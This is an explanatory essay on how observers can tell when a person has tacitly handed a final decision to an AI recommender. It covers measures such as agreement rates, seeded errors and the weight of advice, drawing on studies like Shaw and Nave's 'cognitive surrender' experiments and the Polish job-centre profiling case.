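# Behavioural signs that a person has handed a final decision to an AI system, and how far they can be trusted

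## What does it mean to hand a final decision to an AI system?

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend decisions that a person formally makes. A doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, a loan officer a credit rating, and a caseworker a proposed ruling on a claim. Each may depart from the recommendation and is responsible for the result. Some of them sometimes accept the system's answer without judging the case themselves, though nobody told them to and the files don't show it. An observer can't see whether a person exercised judgement, and has to infer it from their behaviour.

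A benefits officer might decide claims for a disability allowance on a screen that shows each applicant's file beside an AI system's recommendation to pay or refuse. She chooses whether to pay the claim, then signs. Her signature makes the choice a final decision, meaning one that takes effect unless someone reverses it. If she refuses the claim, the applicant gets no money unless an appeal succeeds.

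She could do this job in at least three ways. As a weighing officer, she reads the file and treats the recommendation as one piece of evidence, much as she would a colleague's opinion. As an independent officer, she reads the file and makes up her mind before she looks at the recommendation, which happens to match. As a signing officer, she looks at the recommendation and signs it, whatever it is.

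Suppose that each version of her gets the same hundred claims, that the system recommends refusing thirty, and that the weighing officer finds no reason to differ on any of them. The department's database then holds three identical records: seventy claims paid, thirty refused, no departures from the AI. The difference lies in what would have happened otherwise. Had a software fault turned one "refuse" into "pay", the signing officer would have paid. The independent officer would have refused as before. The weighing officer might have gone either way, depending on how strong the file looked to her. (Experiments that vary the AI's answer exploit this difference.)

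A person delegates a final decision to an AI system when they let its answer settle the matter and their own judgement of the case plays no part. Only the signing officer does this. The recommendation may sway the weighing officer heavily, perhaps too heavily, but her reading of the file could still change the result. In practice the boundary is blurred. An officer who skims each file for glaring problems and otherwise signs is somewhere in between, and the same officer may read files closely in the morning but sign without reading them by the end of the day.

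### The right to decide and control over the decision

Economists have described this gap between signing off on a decision and controlling it among people in organisations. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board they barely control, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

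Their model has a principal, who has the last word, and an agent, who looks into possible projects and recommends one. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability p, and raising p costs her time and effort. The agent learns it with probability q. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average; α runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how far his preferences fit hers. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

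pB + (1 − p)q·αB − the cost of her effort.

The middle term covers rubber-stamping. If, for illustration, p = 0.2, q = 0.9 and α = 0.8, the principal goes by the agent's word in (1 − p)q = 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, although she could overrule him in every one. His proposals bring her 0.576B on top of the 0.2B she gets from her own knowledge, so rubber-stamping is her best response when she knows that she has too little information to decide herself.

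Anything that makes it harder for her to inform herself lowers p and moves real authority towards the agent. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes, and argue that, in a sense, even optimal organisations always have overloaded superiors. If the department raises the benefits officer's quota from fifteen claims a day to sixty, the recommendation can come to determine the outcomes even though her job description hasn't changed. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) similarly argues that anyone formally supervising an AI needs the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest its output, or the role shrinks to quick endorsement.

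*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI decision support. Real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, and an AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs shapes decisions through both. Aghion and Tirole's theory does not fit this case exactly. Their agent has his own interests, and much of the theory concerns how to make him work harder, a problem that does not arise with software. Their uninformed principal can also choose to do nothing, whereas the officer must pay or refuse. Finally, they use "delegation" only for the open transfer of formal authority, but the signing officer formally keeps the right to decide even though the recommendation determines the outcome.

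### Consultation and delegation, open and tacit

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes delegation from consultation. Someone who consults an AI system asks it for information or suggestions but keeps full control of the final decision, and may edit or discard its output. Someone who delegates transfers the authority to decide, for instance by adopting the proposed answer or leaving the output unrevised. By these definitions, the weighing officer consults and the signing officer delegates. But they don't clearly classify an officer who checks the recommendation against the whole file and finds nothing to change, because she also leaves the output unrevised, even though she has judged the case thoroughly herself.

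Their experiment avoided the difficulty by making the handover explicit. Each of 240 participants was given thirty questions, ten each on grammar, travel planning and the content of pictures. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer for them, and they saw the AI's answer only after choosing. Nobody who chose the AI could have judged its answer first, so the choice counts as delegation on any definition. This design also limits how far the results apply to the benefits officer, who sees the recommendation before she signs and has never explicitly chosen to let the AI decide.

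The signing officer's case would be tacit delegation, in which nobody declares that the decision has been handed over and the person formally remains the one who decides. This need not involve bad faith. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that excessive reliance on AI, a related problem, typically arises without any intent to offload responsibility. The officer may sincerely believe that she reviews every claim, since she does see each one. Her own account is therefore weak evidence of whether she has delegated the decision.

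All three versions of the officer sit at the same screen with the same two options, yet two of them judge the case, so the set-up alone can't show whether a person has handed over the decision. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, come close to saying that it can. They write that when a tool proposes a single output and the user can only accept or reject it, the AI effectively makes the choice and the human merely approves or dismisses it. That describes the signing officer well, but not the two who judge the case.

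The set-up does matter when an AI system shapes the material a person decides from. The blogger benjosaur builds AI tools in government under an instruction to ensure that decision making is "not delegated" to AI. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, he doubts that the instruction is as simple as it sounds. His example is software that sorts the public's responses to a consultation into themes. Choosing the themes takes judgement and loses information, and the result narrows the range of policies that will look reasonable to the minister. Similarly, if an AI system summarised the benefits applicant's medical letters, the officer who weighs the evidence would weigh only what the summary had left in, however conscientious she was. She would still make the final decision, but she would have less to decide. benjosaur adds that accountability is no substitute for deciding, because a person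 could willingly take the blame for every decision without making any of them.

### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Writers on the subject often conflate delegation with trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of another's actions. Reliance means acting on an AI's answer, whether or not one has judged it first. The signing officer therefore relies on the system, and so does the weighing officer when she follows a recommendation that helped to persuade her. An officer can also rely on a system without trusting it, as when she thinks it mediocre but signs its recommendations because forty claims are waiting. Conversely, *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people mostly kept control even when they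 trusted the system highly.

A measurement can easily blur these distinctions, as the case of the independent officer shows. Her decision matches the AI's answer, but she does not rely on that answer because she does not act on it. Guo, Wu, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation, and separate it from her ability to tell one kind of case from another. The definition is clear, but a researcher who estimates the probability by counting matches will count the independent officer's decisions as reliance too. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, object more generally that alignment with the AI does not reveal how its advice influenced the person, who may already have held the same view.

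Overreliance is acting on an AI's answer when the answer is wrong. Whether someone has overrelied depends on whether the answer was right, so overreliance can occur with or without delegation. The weighing officer overrelies if she abandons a sound reading of the file because of a mistaken recommendation, though she has delegated nothing. The signing officer delegates every claim but overrelies only on those that the system gets wrong. Some authors use the word more broadly; Ibrahim and colleagues also count undesirable delegation to a system. The narrower sense separates two questions that an auditor will want to ask, who decided and whether the decision was right.

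Delegating can also be sensible. Suppose the officer gets 85 claims in a hundred right working alone and the system gets 95. If she always signs its recommendation, five applicants get a wrong decision, compared with fifteen if she ignores it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways of grading the same behaviour. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a correct recommendation or rejects an incorrect one. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person defers to an AI whose expected performance is better than her own, however the particular case turns out. If the officer always signs, she overrelies in five cases by the first standard, but her reliance is appropriate in all hundred by the second.

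Raees and Papangelis would judge her more harshly. They favour defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference, and they regard someone who accepts everything from an accurate system as merely complying, even if her results improve. The disagreement depends on whether she could spot some of the five errors. Reading the files would be better than just signing if she could, but it would only waste time if her changes spoiled as many good recommendations as they corrected bad ones. A definition can't settle which is true in a given office.

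### Deciding the case and deciding the rule

In one kind of delegation, the person exercises a good deal of judgement beforehand. Suppose the officer spends a month deciding routine renewals on her own and comparing her decisions with the system's. Appeals and later evidence show that the system made fewer mistakes, so she adopts a rule of following the AI on renewals where the applicant reports no change. From then on she delegates each of those decisions, because her judgement plays no part in them, although she decided on the rule herself.

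*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) gives the general account. It distinguishes a first-order decision, which is the choice in the case at hand, from a second-order decision, which is the choice, before such cases arise, of a strategy for avoiding them or making them easier. Rules are one such strategy. Delegation to another party is another, and it ranges from consultation to a grant of full authority. On this account, people sensibly choose among strategies by trying to keep down the combined burden of making decisions and harm from mistakes. A rule takes thought in advance but saves it later, and it will go wrong in cases that its author did not foresee. A presumption is softer than a rule. For example, the officer might follow the AI on renewals unless she comes across a new medical letter, in which case she judges the claim herself.

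*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions delegate authority by approving rules rather than each individual action, and proposes the same for AI systems. An AI system would have a defined set of actions it may take by itself, a boundary at which it must ask, and an area beyond that boundary where it must escalate the matter or abstain.

Whether the law would let a benefits officer adopt such a rule by herself is a separate question. Someone watching her handle any given renewal may not be able to tell whether she is following a considered rule or has stopped caring. The difference lies in the earlier month of comparison, or in periodic tests, if she does any, of whether the rule still holds.

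### Signs, and what to test them against

An observer who cannot see judgement directly has to use a proxy, something observable that stands in for something that is not. For example, a parent takes a child's temperature to check for infection. A laboratory test serves as the criterion, the more direct measure used to test the proxy. The validity of a measure is how well it captures what people say it captures. Fever has some validity as a sign of infection, but heatstroke also raises the temperature, and a child can have an infection without a fever.

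Five signs might serve as proxies for tacit delegation:

- Agreement. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer; the rest are overrides.
- Checking. The cross-checking rate is the share of AI answers that the person tests against another source before acting.
- Speed. Time to action runs from the moment the AI's answer is available to the moment the person acts on it.
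- Borrowed wording. Vocabulary convergence is the movement of a person's wording towards the wording of the model's output.
- Vague talk about responsibility. The officer says that a claim "came back as a refusal" where she might have said "I refused it".

Testing any of these signs requires a criterion, and choosing one requires agreement on what the sign is supposed to reveal. Research on reliance has not reached that agreement. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively and sorted them under three different views of what it is. Delegation, as defined by the signing officer, is at least a narrower concept. The criterion has to show whether her decision would have followed the AI's answer whatever that answer was. One possible criterion is whether she catches a seeded error, a known mistake deliberately placed in the AI's output.

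## How could one establish directly that the AI's answer settled the decision?

The most direct test is to change the AI's answer while keeping the case the same, and see whether the decision changes. A department can't do this perfectly with one officer and one claim, because the officer would remember the claim the second time. But it can pair similar claims and randomly choose which one in each pair arrives with a recommendation to pay and which with a recommendation to refuse. Over enough pairs, any sizeable difference in the decisions must come from the recommendation.

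Suppose officers pay 90% of the claims that arrive with a recommendation to pay, and 30% of the matching claims that arrive with a recommendation to refuse. The influence of the AI's answer is the difference, 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. If officers never go against a recommendation just to be contrary, the claims divide into three groups. Officers would pay 30% and refuse 10% whatever the system recommended, and would follow its recommendation on the other 60%.

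An average of 0.60 doesn't show how the system's influence is spread across officers. Every officer might follow it on about 60% of her claims, or six officers in ten might accept every recommendation while the other four ignore the system and pay three-quarters of their claims regardless. Both patterns produce payment rates of 90% and 30%. To tell them apart, the department needs an estimate for each officer, but with fifty claims under each recommendation, an estimate of 0.60 for one officer has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way.

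Even a high figure for one officer wouldn't show that she had delegated, because she can examine an answer carefully and still let it tip the decision. Suppose the weighing officer has read a file and thinks the applicant is as likely to qualify as not. She knows that the system gets nine claims in ten right. If its mistakes are unrelated to what she saw in the file, a recommendation to pay should make her 90% sure that he qualifies, and a recommendation to refuse should make her 90% sure that he doesn't. Either way, the AI's answer settles the claim. Now suppose that after reading the file she had put the odds at 99 to 1 against him. On the same assumption, a recommendation to pay would shorten the odds only to 11 to 1 against, and she would refuse, whereas the signing officer would pay in both cases.

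The test therefore needs a second half, which keeps the recommendation the same and changes the file. An officer who has delegated her decisions will change them when the recommendation changes, but not when only the file does. A shortcut is to attach a recommendation to a file that plainly contradicts it, since anyone who has judged the case should object.

### An experiment with deliberately wrong answers

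In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) changed an AI's answers in three experiments, with a pooled analysis of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, many people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

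Participants typed in their own answers and could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short rationale each time. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but the model's age matters little here because the researchers dictated its answers to the test questions.

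In Study 1, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the questions right. Another 238 had access to it. They got 71.0% right on questions where it was set to be correct, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% right where it was set to be wrong, a loss of just over 14 points (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include the questions, a little under half, on which participants did not consult the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were therefore right 92.7% of the time when it was right and at most 20.2% of the time when it was wrong, and the difference between these rates puts the influence of its answer at 0.72 or more. People with access also reported higher confidence, 77% on average against 65% for those without, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

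Study 2 gave some of its 485 participants thirty seconds per question and the rest unlimited time. With the chatbot available, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 38.9% under time pressure, about as much as it fell on a question that participants had to answer without the chatbot. Time pressure did not make people follow the chatbot more. Among those who consulted it, people under time pressure followed 72.3% of its wrong answers and 67.4% of its correct ones, compared with 74.6% and 80.3% among people with unlimited time. Time pressure mainly hurt people who rejected the chatbot's answer. In the pooled data, when people under time pressure consulted a faulty chatbot, they rejected its wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases. In another 13.8%, they rejected its answer and still got the question wrong.

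Payment and feedback had a larger effect on whether participants followed the AI's answers. In Study 3, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group still accepted more than half of the wrong AI answers they consulted, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the correct ones.

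### Is "cognitive surrender" delegation?

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender". They describe it as accepting the AI's answer as one's own without verifying it or deliberating, which is very close to delegation. But they measure how often people follow wrong answers, which is overreliance and not necessarily delegation. Across the three studies, people followed the wrong answer in 73.2% of the cases where they had consulted a faulty chatbot.

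Someone given the bat-and-ball problem may first think "ten cents". If the chatbot explains why the answer is five, she works through the explanation, sees that it is right and changes her mind. If it gives a plausible rationale for ten, she reads that too and keeps her answer because the rationale seems to confirm it. Her final answer matches the chatbot's in both cases, and the second counts as surrender even though she considered the explanation each time. Such people may be common, because participants without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong.

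The published figures give a rough estimate of how often people answered incorrectly because of the chatbot when they would otherwise have been right. Its wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions, but participants consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If having the chatbot available made no difference on the other questions, accuracy on those where they consulted it must have fallen by about 27 points. So people followed the faulty chatbot in about 80 of every 100 consultations, and in roughly 27 of those 80 they would otherwise have answered correctly. In most of the rest, they would probably have been wrong without it. Some of these people may still have copied its answer without thinking, but the data cannot distinguish them from the woman with the hunch.

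The third study gives some reason to think that copying was common. People rejected twice as many wrong answers when money was at stake, so many of them could presumably have caught the errors without that incentive but didn't try. However, the group that earned money also received feedback showing that the chatbot was often wrong, so they may have become warier without having been careless earlier. Delegation probably makes up a large part of what Shaw and Nave measured, but their method can't measure its share. The experiments also used short puzzles with no consequences for anyone else, and Shaw and Nave caution that people may behave differently outside the laboratory.

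### Seeded errors at work

An employer could use the same method by seeding errors in the recommendations that staff receive. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener that the weapon was fake. In both cases the tester knows the right answer in advance, and the person decides in the course of ordinary work without knowing that it is a test. The analogy is imperfect because a screener who misses a fake weapon has overlooked something in the picture, while an officer who misses a seeded error has accepted a recommendation that the file contradicts.

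In the benefits office, a seeded error might be a recommendation to refuse a claim because a medical letter is missing, when the letter is in the file. Suppose officers who read the file catch such errors 80% of the time. An officer who reads would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), so three misses are strong evidence that she doesn't read. But if officers who read catch only 30% of them, she would miss three in a row about a third of the time, and the misses would be very weak evidence. The department therefore has to measure how often people catch the error when they judge the file themselves, for instance by giving the same claims to officers who see no recommendation. Shaw and Nave had such a comparison group, which scored 45.8%, so following a wrong answer in their experiment is weak evidence about any one person.

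An error can be too subtle or too obvious to show whether an officer checks the system's recommendations. If a doctor's letter contains a false statement and the system repeats it, even the most careful officer will repeat it too. An officer who only glances at each recommendation might still notice one that refuses a claim because the applicant is 212 years old, and she would pass the test without reading any files. An employer could therefore include errors of graded difficulty and compare her with unaided colleagues at each level. If she catches the obvious errors as often as they do but the moderately hard ones much less often, she is probably skimming.

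Seeding errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. If the system gets 95 of every 100 claims right, adding five seeded errors per hundred doubles the mistakes the officer sees. She may become more suspicious of the system or start looking for the seeded errors, especially if someone tells her after each one she misses, and the department would then be measuring how she behaves under inspection.

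The most serious objection is that an applicant may lose money they are entitled to if an officer misses a seeded refusal on a live claim. The department can hold back every seeded decision until a second person has corrected it, but this delays payment to people who never agreed to take part. Using closed claims avoids the harm, but only works if the officers don't recognise them.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

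Instead of planting errors, researchers can find out what the person would have decided alone. They ask for her answer, show her the AI's, and let her revise her own. The design comes from experiments on human advice, in which the person deciding is called the "judge" and the source of advice the "advisor".

Where the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer).

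Suppose an officer estimates that an applicant needs 10 hours of care a week, the AI recommends 20, and she settles on 16. The weight she gave the advice is (16 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.6, meaning she moved 60% of the way to the AI's figure. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it in full. If the AI also recommends 10, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If it recommends 10.5 and she rounds up to 11, the weight is 2, which exaggerates a trivial change. Averages can also mislead, because an officer who adopts half of the recommendations outright and ignores the other half has the same average as one who always splits the difference.

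For decisions such as paying or refusing, researchers often use the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people switch from their first answer to the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that both measures only describe how people use advice and don't show whether they were right to use it.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) classify each case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They exclude the four in which the first answer and the advice are the same, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They derive two measures from the other four. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance is the share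 of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which she keeps her own answer.

Suppose an officer and the system disagree on 25 of 100 claims, and later evidence shows that the system was right on 20 of them and the officer on five. She switches to the system's answer on 16 of the 20, so her relative AI reliance is 0.80. She keeps her own answer on two of the five, so her relative self-reliance is 0.40. Always switching would give scores of 1 and 0, never switching would give 0 and 1, and switching at random, at any rate, would give two scores that add up to about 1. This officer's scores add up to 1.20, so she seems to tell good recommendations from bad a little better than chance, though five claims are far too few to be sure.

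The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people whose explanations listed only the features behind it. They were also less likely to keep their own correct answer than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were very uncertain (the gain could be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%, the loss from 1.0% to 24.6%), but people shown examples seem to have followed the AI more without judging its advice much better.

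The first answer is also the design's main weakness as a test for delegation. An officer who has to write down her own decision before she sees the recommendation must judge the case, at least a little, so the design changes her behaviour before measuring it. It can still show whether she gives up her view easily, but not whether she would have formed one during a normal working day with forty claims waiting.

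It is uncertain how much asking people to answer before they see the AI's prediction changes the results. Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some answered before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw it from the start. The study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups, though a later reanalysis of the data gave some reason to reconsider how alike they were. Equal accuracy also wouldn't show that both groups reached their answers in the same way, which is what an observer of delegation needs to know. A safer design, used by Shaw and Nave, takes the unaided answers from separate people, though it allows comparisons only between groups.

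### Following often and following well

That reanalysis comes from Guo and colleagues, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They argue that the usual notion of appropriate reliance, which is judged by outcomes, conflates how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it. They measure how often people follow the AI by the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, leaving out agreements as Schemmer and colleagues do. To isolate how well people choose, they ask how well an ideally rational person would do if she had to follow the AI just as often.

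The officer with 25 disagreements follows the system on 19 of them and gets 18 decisions right. If the files hold enough information to settle every claim, an ideal officer would get all 25 right. An ideal officer who had to follow the system exactly 19 times would do so on 19 of the 20 claims where it was right and keep her own answer on the other six, getting 24 right. Following the system at the wrong rate therefore accounts for only one of the real officer's seven mistakes, and choosing the wrong claims on which to follow it accounts for the other six. Guo and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, and express both as a fraction of the improvement that a perfect combination of person and AI would make over the better of the two alone.

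The distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not clearly improve their performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI more than they should have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so advice to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations raised its measure of appropriate reliance by two to four points, but people followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and they overrode about as many wrong answers with explanations as without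 (37.7% and 40.0%).

The signing officer follows the system in all 25 disagreements and gets 20 right, two more than the officer who tries to choose. By this accounting, her discrimination loss is zero, because someone who always follows the system can't pick the wrong cases to follow it in. The quality of her decisions therefore doesn't reveal that she has delegated them. Her 100% follow rate suggests it but doesn't prove it. Guo and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI outperformed people so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from human answers. A thoughtful person in that position might follow the AI nearly every time.

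Researchers have been slow to settle on any of these measures. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 some measure of overreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, eight the switch fraction and one the weight of advice. Studies also define overreliance differently, so their rates may not count the same people. If a person starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it, she has overrelied according to the older definition, but Schemmer and colleagues would not count her.

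Twenty of the 22 studies had participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, at least in part of the study, and 20 relied on novices, mostly crowd workers. Seven simulated the AI. Most of the evidence therefore describes people who had little experience of the task and had already committed themselves to an answer. An experienced official who sees the recommendation together with the file differs on both counts. None of the common measures tests whether she would have signed the opposite recommendation just as readily.

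### Delegation as an explicit choice

Some experiments, such as the one by Biswas and colleagues, make people say when they want the AI to decide, so researchers don't have to infer it from behaviour. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studies both this kind of choice and ordinary advice-taking in the same people. In its quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents built by other competitors.

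In the first part of each round, anyone could buzz in and answer, including a team's two AI teammates. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut out the whole team. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. If they left it unmuted, they let it answer for them without seeing its answer first. In the second part, the players agreed on their own answer, then saw both AI teammates' suggestions, with confidence scores and explanations. They then settled on a final answer. The tournaments produced 387 decisions from the first part and 1,440 from the second.

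Players made 73% of their muting decisions after the best moment, often when the AI had already lost them points. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on throughout. With visible suggestions, however, their more common mistake was to reject good advice. They missed a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. A muted AI's suggestions still appeared in the second part, so a team could stop an agent from acting alone and still use its knowledge. People's willingness to let an AI act unseen may therefore be a poor guide to how they treat an answer they can see, and tacit delegation in an office usually involves an answer they can see.

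The experiment also bears on the cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI teammates agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other's correct answer 64.5% of the time. An AI's agreement can evidently help settle a decision by ending the search for a better answer, and a measure based only on disagreements with a single adviser will miss this.

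A choice to delegate can be less explicit than it looks. An AI teammate was active unless somebody muted it, so a team that had forgotten about it would appear to have delegated on purpose. Players could also still buzz in first, and did on 17.9% of the questions, so their choice was closer to that of an officer who lets routine renewals go through automatically but can still pull one out.

Explicit delegation is useful for testing behavioural signs because researchers know who delegated. Researchers could tell some participants to sign whatever the AI recommends and others to judge every case, then see whether speed or wording separates the two groups. However, people who sign on instruction may behave differently from people who have drifted into it, partly because they have no reason to look as if they are judging the case.

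### What a usable criterion needs

The easiest criterion to obtain would be people's own reports of how much they rely on the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425), so one accounted for about 18% of the variation in the other. Following a recommendation isn't the same as delegating the decision, so the link between reported reliance and delegation could be even weaker.

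A better test has to vary the recommendation independently of the file, use files clear enough for a careful reader to notice a conflict, and leave the officer's routine unchanged. A benefits office could do this with closed claims whose correct outcome is known. Officers who see no recommendation would decide the claims first, and the department would keep the claims that, say, 95% of these officers got right. It would then slip those claims into the ordinary queue, randomly give each a right or a wrong recommendation, and stop the resulting decisions from taking effect.

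If the AI makes twenty wrong recommendations, an officer who reads her files should overturn about nineteen, and one who signs without reading them should overturn none. Ten would be harder to interpret, because the officer might read half of her files or read all of them badly. With only twenty claims, the true rate at which she overturns wrong recommendations could also be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Some harder claims would help distinguish the two explanations, as would the times of her decisions, if most of her misses came at the end of the day.

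Twenty seeded claims per officer is a lot for a small office, and spreading them over a year would mix periods in which an officer worked differently. The result would also describe her habits over that time and couldn't establish whether she had delegated a particular refusal last March, since nobody can go back and change the recommendation she saw. But it would give researchers a delegation rate for each officer, measured independently of how fast she works or how she words her letters, and they could check those signs against it.

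## What does a high rate of agreement with the AI show?

The benefits office could work out every officer's agreement rate in an afternoon. Its database already holds the recommendation and the decision on each claim, so nobody has to plant errors or ask officers for their own answers first. Experimenters use the measure too. Raees and Papangelis found it in eight of the 22 studies they examined.

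The trouble is that two competent judges of the same claim will usually agree anyway. Suppose the officer and the system are each right on 95% of claims, the only answers are "pay" and "refuse", and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905.

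She therefore matches the system 90.5% of the time without looking at its recommendation. If she delegates a random half of her claims and judges the rest alone, her agreement rate rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.905 = 95.25%, an increase of less than five percentage points.

Over 100 claims, an officer would average 9.5 overrides if she judged every claim and 4.75 if she delegated half. Chance can easily hide that difference. If the department flagged every officer with six or fewer overrides, it would wrongly flag about 15% of those who judge every claim and miss about 20% of those who delegate half. With 500 claims per officer and a suitable cut-off, both error rates would fall below 5%.

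A worse problem is that the department doesn't know how many overrides to expect from an officer who judges every claim, and more claims don't solve it. The number depends on how accurate she and the system are and on how often they make the same mistakes.

| Assumptions | Overrides per 100 claims if she judges all of them | Overrides per 100 claims if she delegates half |
|---|---|---|
| Both right 95% of the time, independent errors | 9.5 | 4.75 |
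| Both right 99% of the time, independent errors | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Both right 95% of the time, four of their five errors shared | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Officer right 85%, system 95%, independent errors | 18.5 | 9.25 |

An officer and the system are likely to make the same mistakes whenever the file is misleading, for instance because a doctor's letter understates an applicant's condition. An officer who judges every claim but shares slightly more than half of the system's mistakes will agree with it 95.25% of the time, the same rate as the officer who delegates half of her claims. Comparing colleagues can also mislead, because a weaker officer who delegates half of her claims overrides the system 9.25% of the time, almost as often as a stronger one who delegates none.

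Delegation might not raise the agreement rate. If the only claims the officer signs unread are ones on which she would have agreed with the AI anyway, she overrides it as often as before.

The rate is also a poor guide to the quality of the decisions. If the system is right on 95 claims in a hundred and the officer overrides five, she could have corrected all five of its mistakes and got all 100 right, or rejected five correct recommendations and got only 90 right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) derives the general range of possible accuracy. The range is widest when the agreement rate equals the AI's accuracy, and it shrinks to zero as agreement approaches 100%, where the person reproduces the AI's results.

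### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. The software added up points for 24 items, such as age, disability and length of unemployment, so it was far simpler than a current AI system. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes its role as advising caseworkers. The government withdrew the software after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds.

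Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's result, and according to early statistics they refused it in just under one case in a hundred. Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote a 2015 report on the system for the digital rights group Panoptykon, cites the figure in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, but doesn't say how many cases it covers.

It is hard to believe that the Polish clerks independently reached the software's answer 99 times in a hundred. On a yes-or-no question with independent errors, both the clerks and the software would have to be right about 99.5% of the time to agree that often, and the clerks had three groups to choose from. They could also have agreed that often by sharing nearly all of the software's mistakes. But in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change.

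Niklas says clerks rarely intervened, mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Disagreeing also took more work. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software recorded any change to a profile, and the clerk was supposed to type in a justification. If a clerk thought a profile was wrong but left it unchanged for these reasons, she had delegated the decision even though she had judged the case, because her judgement didn't affect the result. More time per case would do little to change this if she feared her supervisor.

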